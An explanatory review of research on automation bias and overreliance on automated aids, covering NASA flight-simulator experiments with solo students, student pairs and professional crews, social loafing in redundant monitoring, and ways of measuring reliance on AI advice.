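# Human-machine teaming and overreliance on automated aids

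## Overreliance on automated aids and what teaming is meant to fix

An automated aid is a system that monitors a process, raises alerts or recommends an action while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include collision warnings in aircraft, drug alerts in hospital software, and AI models that mark a scan as suspicious and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Organisations introduce such aids largely to reduce human error, and the aids often succeed because they are usually right. But people who work with an aid also tend to miss problems that it misses and to follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this tendency since the 1990s, first in aviation and later in medicine, military command and work with AI.

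Many proposed remedies for overreliance are called teaming, such as having a second person share the monitoring or designing the machine as a partner rather than a tool. Whether these remedies help depends on what goes wrong when one person uses one aid.

### The errors

Overreliance means depending on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind, because pressures such as saving time or reducing workload also affect whether a person relies on a system.

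Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and checking information oneself. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a pilot misses a drop in fuel pressure because no warning lights up and the pilot never looks at the fuel gauge. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, even though the engine's instruments read normal.

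The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, which some sources call algorithm aversion. A pilot who ignores a true terrain warning after several false ones is underrelying. A remedy that only makes people suspicious of their aids would replace overreliance with underreliance.

### Monitoring with and without an aid

Inattentive people miss things with or without an aid, so a count of missed events alone does not show that the aid caused the misses. In *Automation*, a research report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka dealt with this by giving the same events to people who had no aid.

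Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights, each just over eight minutes long, on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to using a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a moving target. At the same time, they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map and another whenever a gauge's needle entered its red zone. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight flights included 100 events in all.

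Half of the students had an aid, which displayed a message about each event and the action to take. It gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong directive for another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could check the aid just by looking at another part of the screen.

On the six events without a message, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18. Neither group had a prompt on these events, so the difference came from what the aided students had stopped doing for themselves. Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as noticing the event, so a miss was a failure to notice it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59 percent accuracy.) The aided students also followed 3.92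 of the six wrong directives on average. Nearly half followed five or all six, and only one followed none.

The aided group still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the scores were 83.03 and 71.85.

The students estimated that the aid caught about 81 percent of events on average, though it actually caught 94 percent. Skitka found no measurable reduction in workload, as the two groups tracked the target equally well and rated the task equally hard. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the flights, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done. They were also novices with little practice and only course credit at stake, so the exact rates should not be applied to a working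 cockpit.

### Better on average, with new errors

The two results are consistent once the events are split by whether the aid was right. On the 88 ordinary events, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it, a gain of 13 percentage points. On the 12 events where the aid failed, the totals imply that aided students averaged 5.64 correct responses and unaided students 11.83, a loss of 52 percentage points. The loss per event was four times the gain, but the aid worked more than seven times as often as it failed, so the aided students still gave more correct responses overall.

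In general, if an aid is right in a share *a* of cases, adds *g* to a person's accuracy in those cases and takes away *l* in the rest, its net effect is

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

With Skitka's figures, this is zero when the aid is right about 80 percent of the time. The threshold is rough, since people rely less on an aid that fails more often, and Skitka scored the two kinds of event by slightly different rules. Still, it shows that average performance can improve even when the aid does large harm in rare cases. Some of that harm is also new, because without an aid there is no false directive to follow. The unaided students got nearly all of those six events right.

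The same pattern appears in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a 2017 experiment in which correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, while incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software gave no alert for a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than a control group without the software. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rare failures cause, which an average score does not measure.

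### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated process, overlaps with automation bias, and that both come from how people divide limited attention among competing tasks. Earlier research had treated the two separately.

A person might have to steer, watch a map and watch gauges, with an aid that also monitors the gauges. Because the aid is usually right, checking the gauges rarely reveals anything new, whereas a lapse in steering shows at once. The person therefore pays more attention to steering. Checking the gauges less has no bad consequences while the aid works, so each uneventful stretch strengthens the habit, though noticing a failure weakens it. If this account is right, complacency should appear mainly when people have several things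 to do at once, and it did in the experiments in the review, among experts as well as novices.

Omission errors follow directly, since the person is not looking when the aid fails to give a warning. Commission errors can arise when the person acts without checking, checks but discounts what the instrument shows, or looks at the instrument without taking in the reading. Telling people to check may not prevent this last kind of error, because they can comply and still miss that the instrument contradicts the aid.

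Some reduction in checking is sensible, because an aid that needed as much watching as the process itself would be useless. Overreliance begins when people check less than the aid's error rate and the stakes call for. One of Skitka's results is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. If the aided students had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but they did not.

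### Measuring overreliance

When a person follows correct advice from an aid, the action is the same whether they checked the advice carefully or obeyed it blindly. Checking and blind obedience lead to different actions only when the aid is wrong, so a measure of overreliance must use only those cases.

Many experiments report measures of reliance that don't depend on whether the AI's advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions in which a person's answer matches the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which tracks how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The agreement fraction is further flawed because it counts people who would have given the same answer unaided, as Ibrahim and colleagues also point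 out.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can mislead. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right in exactly 75 percent of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The group with the fuller display agreed with the AI more often (74 percent, compared with 65 percent) and was more accurate (66.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent). But when the AI was wrong, this group overrode it only 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for the group with the plain display.

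Responses to wrong advice did not differ significantly across the experiment's four groups, but a pooled comparison of displays with and without the separate verdicts found a significant drop in justified overrides, from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. Neither result suggests that people became better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI more, and since it was usually right, their scores rose. Someone who followed it every time would have scored 75 percent, higher than any group's average.

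A better design has each person commit to an answer, then see the advice, then decide again, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. If the first answer already matches the advice, the case reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses. In a task with two options, the disagreements leave four outcomes:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
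| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the aid |

Relative self-reliance is the share of people who kept their answer, among those who started out right and received wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share who changed their answer, among those who started out wrong and received right advice. A study needs both measures because a person who rejects all advice gets a perfect score on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance. Published figures for overreliance are still hard to compare because about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a scheme that also counts cases where both the person and the AI were wrong from the start, which the newer scheme leaves out.

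The two-step design may understate overreliance in jobs where the advice comes first, because committing to an answer probably makes people reluctant to change it. It also cannot measure omission errors, since an aid that gives no alert offers nothing to disagree with. Measuring those errors requires an unaided group facing the same events, as in Skitka's experiment. Overreliance is even harder to measure in conversations with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a model's influence spreads over many turns, and that its answers may be partly right or address questions with no agreed right answer.

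### Three arrangements called teaming

Writers use the word teaming for at least three arrangements, and each rests on a different idea of how overreliance might be reduced.

In a crew, two or more people share one task and one automated aid, as two pilots do on a flight deck. One reason to use a crew is that a second person may catch what the first misses. Skitka's aided students missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events. If a second person missed the same share independently, both would miss only 17 percent of the events. Independence here means that one person's chance of missing an event does not depend on whether the other missed it. Skitka gives a second reason, from research on social facilitation. The mere presence of other people often makes a person work harder at a practised task, so each crew member might monitor more closely than he or she would alone. Skitka later tested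 both ideas with one- and two-person crews.

A person and a machine can also check the same work separately. The person judges without seeing the machine's output, so they cannot copy its mistakes, and any disagreement marks the case for a closer look. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure of this type, in which the answer stands if the human and AI agree, and a second person decides if they differ. The paper applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin lesions, doctored videos and the likelihood of rearrest, and compared it with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. The rule gave more accurate results in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

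In these data, that gain came mostly from reducing underreliance, although the usual argument for separate judgement is that it prevents people from copying the machine. When the AI was correct, people who received its advice after making a different first judgement adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while the second person in the separate procedure sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice rejected it in 80 percent of disagreements, but the second person did so in only 47 percent, because unaided humans tended to go wrong on the same cases as the AI.

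A machine teammate is an automated aid that its makers design or present as a partner, with shared goals and two-way communication. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, describe the field as applying the principles of human teams to groups of people and autonomous machines. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* requires that the machine have a high level of agency and be able to communicate, and that the person and machine depend on each other in their tasks. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves the word "teaming" for the closest form of collaboration, which also includes an element of social bonding. An alarm that lights up when a value crosses a limit meets none of these definitions.

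A partner of this sort is meant to give people better grounds for deciding when to follow it. A plain alert does not show the system's confidence or which data it lacked. A machine that communicates both and answers questions might direct a person's attention to the cases where its output is weakest. Mutual dependence might also help, since a person who has to do part of the work keeps using the raw information and is better placed to notice when something does not fit. Begum and Aqlan find a related idea in the studies they reviewed, that people and machines should cover each other's weaknesses, with the machine processing more data than a person can and the person understanding context that the machine misreads. This can reduce overreliance only if the person recognises the misreading when it happens.

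## Two people sharing one automated aid: the NASA crew experiments

Most highly automated workplaces have more than one person available to watch the equipment. But nearly all the early experiments on automation bias tested people working alone, so they could not show whether a colleague would have caught the errors. In the late 1990s, two linked studies for NASA tested pairs. In one, psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center compared pairs of students with students working alone. In the other, at Ames, professional pilots flew simulated flights in two-person crews.

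### What a second person might add

Besides catching what the first person misses, a second person might make the first one more vigilant. The research Skitka drew on for this second effect is mixed. In a 1920 experiment by the psychologist Floyd Allport, 93 percent of participants thought of more word associations in company than alone. Some later experiments found that people performed worse in company, especially at unfamiliar or complex tasks. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that both findings occur because other people's presence strengthens a person's dominant response, which is whatever the person is already most inclined to do in that situation. On this account, company helps when the dominant response is right and hurts when it is wrong.

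Skitka assumed that students in a flight simulator would be most inclined to watch the instruments and respond correctly, so a partner would make them more vigilant. That may not hold when they have an aid, because the aided students in Skitka's earlier experiment followed nearly two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives. If obeying the aid was their dominant response, Zajonc's theory predicts that a partner would make them obey it more. Skitka also noted that a partner might bring no gain, because other people can be distracting and sharing a task can lead to social loafing, in which each person puts in less effort than they would alone.

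### The student experiment

Skitka recruited 144 students, with 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs, and gave everyone the aid. They used the flight simulation from the earlier experiment, with its joystick task, map and gauges, but flew four flights instead of eight. The aid gave no message for six events that needed a response, so each solo student or pair had six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six wrong directives, such as an announcement that a gauge was in its red zone when it was not, and each was a chance to make a commission error. As before, Skitka warned the students that the aid could fail.

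In each pair, Skitka randomly assigned one student as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both learned all the tasks, and Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Only the pilot used the joystick and response buttons. While helping the pilot watch for events, the co-pilot had to solve as many as possible of 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Students who worked alone did everything except the arithmetic.

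The experiment also tested whether instructions could reduce the errors. Before the flights, each student or pair received one of three kinds of training:

- In normal training, students learned that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges.
- In verification training, they learned that they must check every directive.
- In training about errors, they received the same order to check, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. Skitka described omission and commission errors to them and explained how to prevent both, including by watching the instruments when the aid was silent.

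Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every directive on the display for half of the solo students and half of the pairs. She divided the pairs and the solo students evenly among the combinations of training and display. Each pair counted as one unit in the analysis, which compared 48 pairs with 48 solo students.

### Pairs compared with solo students

Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Almost 80 percent made at least two commission errors. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and solo students in either kind of error.

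A result like this can mean that the second person made no difference, or that the difference was too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how large a gain to expect, which Skitka did not estimate. I calculated the estimates below from the averages and standard deviations in the NASA report.

If the co-pilot monitors as well as the pilot and their errors are independent, the pair makes an error only when both people would have made it, so its error rate is the square of one person's rate. The NASA report gives averages for pairs and solo students combined, so the combined rate has to serve as an estimate of one person's rate.

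| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average, out of six | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Error rate per opportunity | 31% | 54% |
| Expected average for a pair with independent checks | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Expected gain from the second person | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Smallest true gain likely to give a significant result (four times in five) | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If pairs did better than solo students, the combined rate understates the solo rate, but allowing for this changes little. If the two members of a pair checked fully independently, a combined average of 1.85 omission errors would mean about 2.6 for solo students and 1.1 for pairs, a gap of 1.5. For commission errors, the figures would be about 3.9 and 2.6, a gap of about 1.4.

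The last row of the table depends on how much the scores varied. Their standard deviations were 1.81 for omission errors and 1.88 for commission errors. With 48 units on each side, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

SD × √(1/48 + 1/48)

which is between 0.37 and 0.38 errors. An observed difference has to be about twice that size, or roughly 0.75 errors, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A true difference has to be larger, about one error, to pass that threshold four times in five, because chance can shrink the difference that an experiment observes. The gains expected from independent checks exceed one error for both kinds of mistake. If the co-pilots had worked as fully independent checks, the experiment would have had a better than 90 percent chance of showing it.

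This calculation overestimates the expected gain because it treats all events as equally hard to notice. When some events are harder than others, two people tend to miss the same ones, even if neither influences the other. Suppose that students missed three of the six unannounced events 10 percent of the time and the other three 52 percent of the time. The average miss rate would still be 31 percent, but a pair would miss an average of 0.84 events instead of 0.6. The second person would then prevent about one error, and the experiment would have had slightly less than an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. The result is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that a pair's error rate is the square of one person's, but weaker evidence against the idea that two people watched separately and had trouble with the same events.

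Differences between people do not shrink the gain in this way if partners are paired at random, because a careless student is then no more likely than anyone else to have a careless partner. The students' error rates differed a great deal. If everyone had shared the same rate, the standard deviations would have been about 1.1 and 1.2, well below the observed 1.8 and 1.9. So many careless pilots should have had a more careful co-pilot who could make up for their mistakes.

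A second crew member may still give a small benefit. If co-pilots caught a third of the omission errors that their pilots would otherwise have made, or a fifth of the commission errors, an experiment of this size would have found either effect significant only about half the time. In a real cockpit, preventing a fifth of the cases in which a pilot follows false advice could be worth the cost of a second person.

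Later descriptions of the experiment largely overlook this possibility. The journal article on the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), described teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based hiring, cites the experiment as evidence that team decision-making is not a suitable way to reduce automation bias. Both treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there was no difference. The data better support Skitka's more modest conclusion in the NASA report that automation bias remains a problem when people work in pairs.

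As a rough comparison, students in Skitka's earlier experiment, who all worked alone, followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives. In the crew experiment, the group with normal training followed 3.84, although half of its units were pairs. If solo students had behaved as before and the members of each pair had checked the aid independently, the average would have been about 3.2. The commission error figures therefore show no sign of a large benefit from a second person.

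The same comparison is less useful for omission errors. Their average fell from 2.44 in the earlier experiment to 1.85, close to the 1.7 expected if two people checked independently, but the aid's more frequent failures may also explain the fall. It failed 12 times in four flights, compared with 12 times in eight flights before. If each flight contained as many events as before, the aid failed about twice as often per event, and people tend to watch an unreliable aid more closely. Solo students may therefore have improved as well, which would also explain why Skitka found no significant difference between them and the pairs.

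### What the co-pilot could do

Co-pilots had limited means of preventing an error. When the aid failed to announce an event, a co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the event and tell the pilot, who then had to press the right button. They had ten seconds to do all this before a gauge returned to normal. When the aid gave a wrong directive, the co-pilot had to read the instruments and object before the pilot responded. The independent-check calculation assumes that whatever the co-pilot notices reaches the pilot in time. Any delay or silence would reduce the benefit, even if the co-pilot monitored well.

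Another part of Skitka's research suggests that a co-pilot who read out the instruments would have been useful. Seventy students imagined piloting a two-engine aircraft. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right, and whether the nearest airport was near or far.

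Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the group had no overall preference and did not discount the gauges, although some students leaned one way or the other. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight simulator came mainly from failing to check the instruments before acting.

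In the scenario, however, both readings were already in front of the student, who had nothing else to do. A co-pilot in the crew experiment had to find the contradiction first while also doing arithmetic, which competed for attention much as the joystick did for the pilot. Skitka told both students to monitor but gave neither of them particular gauges to watch. The experiment therefore tested a second person who shared a general duty to monitor, not one whose only job was to check the aid or one who had to confirm each action before the pilot took it.

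Pairs and solo students also differed in workload. Pairs had to do arithmetic and coordinate with each other, in addition to everything the solo students did. But the co-pilot did not have to steer, which was the most demanding continuous task. These differences have opposite effects, so it is hard to say whether the design was unfair to pairs overall. Giving some co-pilots no arithmetic would have separated the effect of sharing the monitoring from the effect of being busy.

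Real co-pilots are busy too, so the arithmetic made the experiment more realistic. But the students had only a few minutes of practice and worked for course credit, while airline pilots have long training and far more reason to care about a mistake. The students' results may therefore be a poor guide to how often a professional crew would make the same errors.

### Training and the "Verify" prompt

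Training was the only factor Skitka varied that had a significant effect, and it affected only commission errors. Students and pairs who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 after normal training. The average after verification training was 3.31. The group that had learned about errors still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives, even though Skitka had warned them about this mistake shortly before.

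Skitka reported that training about errors worked significantly better than either normal training or verification training. The published figures support only part of this. The NASA report gives an F value, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, of 12.80 for the effect of training. Recalculating F for this report from the printed averages and standard deviations, with 32 students or pairs in each group, gives about 3.8. That is still significant at the 5 percent level, and so is the gap between training about errors and normal training. But the gap of 0.72 errors between training about errors and verification training is not significant on these figures.

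The printed figures leave it uncertain whether training about errors worked better than a plain order to check, and so whether explaining why people fail is what helped. The order may also have helped a little, since students who received it followed about 0.5 fewer wrong directives on average than those with normal training. Skitka found no significant difference between those two groups and concluded that the order had no impact, but an effect of that size would be hard to detect with 32 units in each group.

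The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive, and omission errors occur when the aid gives none. It could have reduced commission errors, but it appeared with correct and incorrect directives alike, so it did not help students tell which ones to doubt. A student who checked a few directives and found them correct would have had little reason to keep checking.

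A similar difference may explain why training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. When the aid gives a wrong directive, a trained person has a definite moment to check it before acting. Nothing prompts a check when a message is missing, so to avoid omission errors a student has to keep looking at the map and gauges throughout the flight, while the joystick task also needs constant attention. Students in Skitka's training were told to do this, but the training did not make it easier.

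Published accounts differ on which errors the training reduced. In the abstract of a 1998 conference paper on the crew research, the group wrote that training reduced omission errors. In the NASA report and in the abstract of the 2000 journal article, Skitka wrote that it reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged. The second version has better support because the NASA report gives each training group's average and the statistical test. Both versions now appear in secondary accounts.

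### Professional crews and the false engine fire

The study at Ames tested whether crews of professional pilots would make the same errors. It followed an experiment in which Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator alone. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the simulated flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. In one event, the aircraft's engine alerting system gave a false fire warning.

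While preparing for the flight, the pilots had received a reminder that five other indicators would help them recognise an engine fire. None of these supported the message, but virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

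The pilots thus knew the right rule but broke it, so ignorance is an unlikely cause. This suggests that training has limits if it only teaches people the rule. It also shows why researchers cannot measure overreliance by asking people what they would do.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then gave two-person crews a false fire message, in a study presented in 1998 and published in full in 2001. Two crews left the engine running and available. They knew that no other sign of fire had appeared, and said so afterwards. In both the solo and crew studies, pilots who shut the engine down tended to remember other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. The researchers called this phantom memory.

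There are at least two ways to explain these false memories. The pilots may have misread the instruments at the time because they expected a fire. Or they may have barely looked at the instruments, if at all, and later filled in what they would normally have seen before shutting down an engine. A pilot who has just shut down an engine, but believes that one message is not enough reason to do so, can reconcile the action with the belief by remembering more evidence than there was. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by questioning pilots after the flight.

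Either explanation would make the second pilot a less reliable check. If both pilots expect a fire, they may misread the same instrument, so their agreement adds little evidence. If the memory forms later, one pilot may confirm the other's account in good faith even though neither saw the sign. The two crews that kept the engine running remembered accurately, which is consistent with the idea that reading the instruments accurately protects against the error, but two crews are too few to establish this. They might also have remembered accurately because they had not shut anything down and so had no action to justify.

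The crew study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, as Skitka pointed out in the NASA report, and this was the main reason for running the student experiment. The crew study can show that professional crews follow false alarms, but not whether they do so less often than one pilot would. In the earlier solo study, virtually every pilot shut down the engine, while two crews in the later study did not. This might reflect a small benefit from the second pilot, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two studies used different pilots at different times.

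Aviation Today also describes a study by other researchers in which 25 percent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. This is further evidence that automation can strongly influence a decision even when there are two pilots. But the study compared kinds of equipment, so it too does not show how many errors the second pilot prevented. Measuring that would require professional pilots to fly the same scenarios with the same aid, some alone and some in crews.

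## Why extra people catch fewer errors than expected

Skitka did not record how often each student looked at the instruments, so the experiment could not show why a second student made so little difference. Later researchers recorded how often people checked an automated system, alone and in pairs, and others logged what groups said while deciding whether to follow an AI. Their results suggest more than one cause. People may check less when they know that someone else is checking too. Two people who see the same aid can both accept the same mistake. Talking a decision over can also lead a group to give the aid's answer more weight.

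A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another. For example, holding each person accountable can make a careless checker work harder, but it can't help two diligent people who both believed the same false message.

### Less effort on a shared task

People pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly with others than alone. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams argued in 1993 that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to help produce a result they value. People monitoring a machine together have little reason to expect this, because one careful person is usually enough to catch a failure and a second person's effort may seem to add nothing.

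Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested 36 participants, nearly all of them students, to see whether this happens (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant, which involved ordering supplies by mental arithmetic, working valves to change the coolant, and monitoring a computer that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the computer displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it would take. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking two buttons to see the raw readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

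Some participants did all of this alone. Others handled the supplies and coolant alone but learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers. The experimenters told them that both partners were responsible and that only their joint result would count. A partition separated the two, and they were not allowed to talk.

Solo participants fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 chambers, while participants with a partner checked 84.56, or 25 percent fewer. The gap widened over the 48 minutes as solo participants checked slightly more and partnered ones slightly fewer. Pairs averaged 125.00 chambers checked by at least one partner, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

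Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but their figures also fit a smaller loss. Two people who checked independently, each as often as a solo participant, would have covered about 137 chambers, 25 more than one person working alone. The pairs achieved about half of that gain. The published test result implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the pairs' advantage of about 6 fewer chambers to 31 more, so the experiment could not rule out even the full gain. The evidence that individuals check less in pairs is stronger than the evidence that pairs gain nothing. The computer also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured checks rather than missed failures.

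The two partners in a pair together made about 169 full checks, enough to cover all 144 chambers once, but about 44 of those checks repeated a partner's work. If the partners had been able to divide the chambers, they could have covered them all with fewer checks, though each chamber would then have had only one checker.

Dietlind Cymek followed this up in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) with two experiments in which the automation did sometimes fail. Participants again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made significantly fewer checks than solo participants and found 25 percent fewer failures. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

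The other partnered participants expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked about as often as solo participants and found about as many failures, and as pairs they did better than one person. The feedback was due only at the end, so it can't have taught them anything during the task, and expecting it was enough to keep them checking. This also suggests that partnered participants in the other group could have checked more but either chose not to or did not notice that they were easing off.

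Individual feedback affects how hard people try, so it need not make them more suspicious of the aid. But it requires a record of who checked what. Skitka's co-pilots had no response buttons of their own, so the results could not show whether a co-pilot had stopped watching. Loafing may therefore have contributed to the pairs' poor performance, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

### How much loafing it takes to cancel a second person

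A loss of 25 percent sounds large, but it is usually too small to wipe out the benefit of a second independent checker. Suppose that someone working alone finds a share *d* of failures, and that each member of a pair finds a quarter less, or 0.75*d*. If they miss failures independently, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75*d*)²

This equals *d* when *d* is 8/9, or about 89 percent.

| Found by one person alone | Found by each loafing partner | Found by the pair, if independent | Pair's advantage |
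|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 61% | +11 points |
| 70% | 53% | 77% | +7 points |
| 89% | 67% | 89% | none |
| 95% | 71% | 92% | −3 points |

Loafing of this size can explain the 2018 result by itself only if solo participants found at least about 89 percent of the failures. At lower rates, loafing alone should have left the pairs with some advantage. Either partners also tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments failed to detect. In the 2016 experiment, solo participants checked 78 percent of the chambers. If they had found failures at that rate, the remaining advantage would have been only about 5 percentage points.

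The same arithmetic applies to Skitka's students, who missed 31 percent of unannounced events, averaged over pairs and solo students. For loafing alone to cancel the benefit of a second student, each partner would have had to notice about 36 percent fewer events than a solo student. A loss that large is possible, but it is well above the one Cymek measured.

Larger crews could be less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent through loafing. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but reliability declines as more people are added, and a large enough crew does worse than someone working alone.

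### Checking one after the other

Many workplaces have people check the same work in sequence. For example, a second radiologist reads the same mammogram, or a second nurse recalculates a dose. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether the second person puts in less effort, and whether seeing the first person's findings affects this.

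Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. Participants could sharpen a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the software record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long. They had no automated aid and no other task.

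In the first experiment, with 60 participants, neither inspector saw the other's marks. Cymek found no sign of loafing. First inspectors, second inspectors and solo inspectors all searched for about the same time and covered about 88 percent of each image. Solo inspectors found 40 percent of the targets, so two working independently would be expected to find about 64 percent. Pairs found 71 percent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but these were rare (3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors).

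In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks covered every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group. Some of the gap between first and second inspectors may have arisen because first inspectors worked harder when they knew that a colleague would see their marks.

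When the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, almost the same as the 3.21 that solo inspectors found. Seeing the marks had not made them noticeably worse at searching for themselves. With only about 20 people in each group, though, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences.

The results were less favourable when people had other work to do. In earlier experiments by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers cut their own checking substantially when they saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, but not when they saw no verdicts. In both cases, pairs still found more defects than solo checkers. A 1997 proofreading experiment found that second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first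 reader was less reliable.

Loafing therefore seems most likely when a checker is busy, can see a partner's results and has learned that the partner is usually right. Cymek notes that it may also occur when the partner is a robot. Hiding the first person's findings from the second removes one of these conditions. This takes little effort when the two checks happen at different times, but is harder on a flight deck, where both people watch the same displays and need to talk.

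### Two people misled by the same aid

People who rely on the same aid can make the same mistake even when they all work hard and don't influence each other. If the aid misses a problem, none of them gets the warning. If it gives a false warning, they all read the same false message, as both pilots did in the professional crews that shut down a healthy engine.

Cymek's inspection experiments are a useful comparison because they involved no aid. When inspectors could not see each other's marks, first inspectors found 50 percent of the targets and second inspectors found 46 percent. If their misses had been fully independent, they would have found 73 percent between them. They found 71 percent, so they missed the same targets only slightly more often than chance would predict. Two people's misses can therefore be nearly independent when they search separately and nothing influences them both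 in the same way. A fuller test would compare pairs who both see the same aid with pairs in which only one member sees it.

Even that second arrangement may not make the two people's errors independent, because cases that a machine gets wrong can also mislead people who never see its output. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, first asked 34 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model had classified the same reviews, 15 correctly and 5 incorrectly, but the workers did not see its answers. The three workers who agreed with the model most often were wrong on 18 percent of the reviews it got right and 60 percent of those it got wrong.

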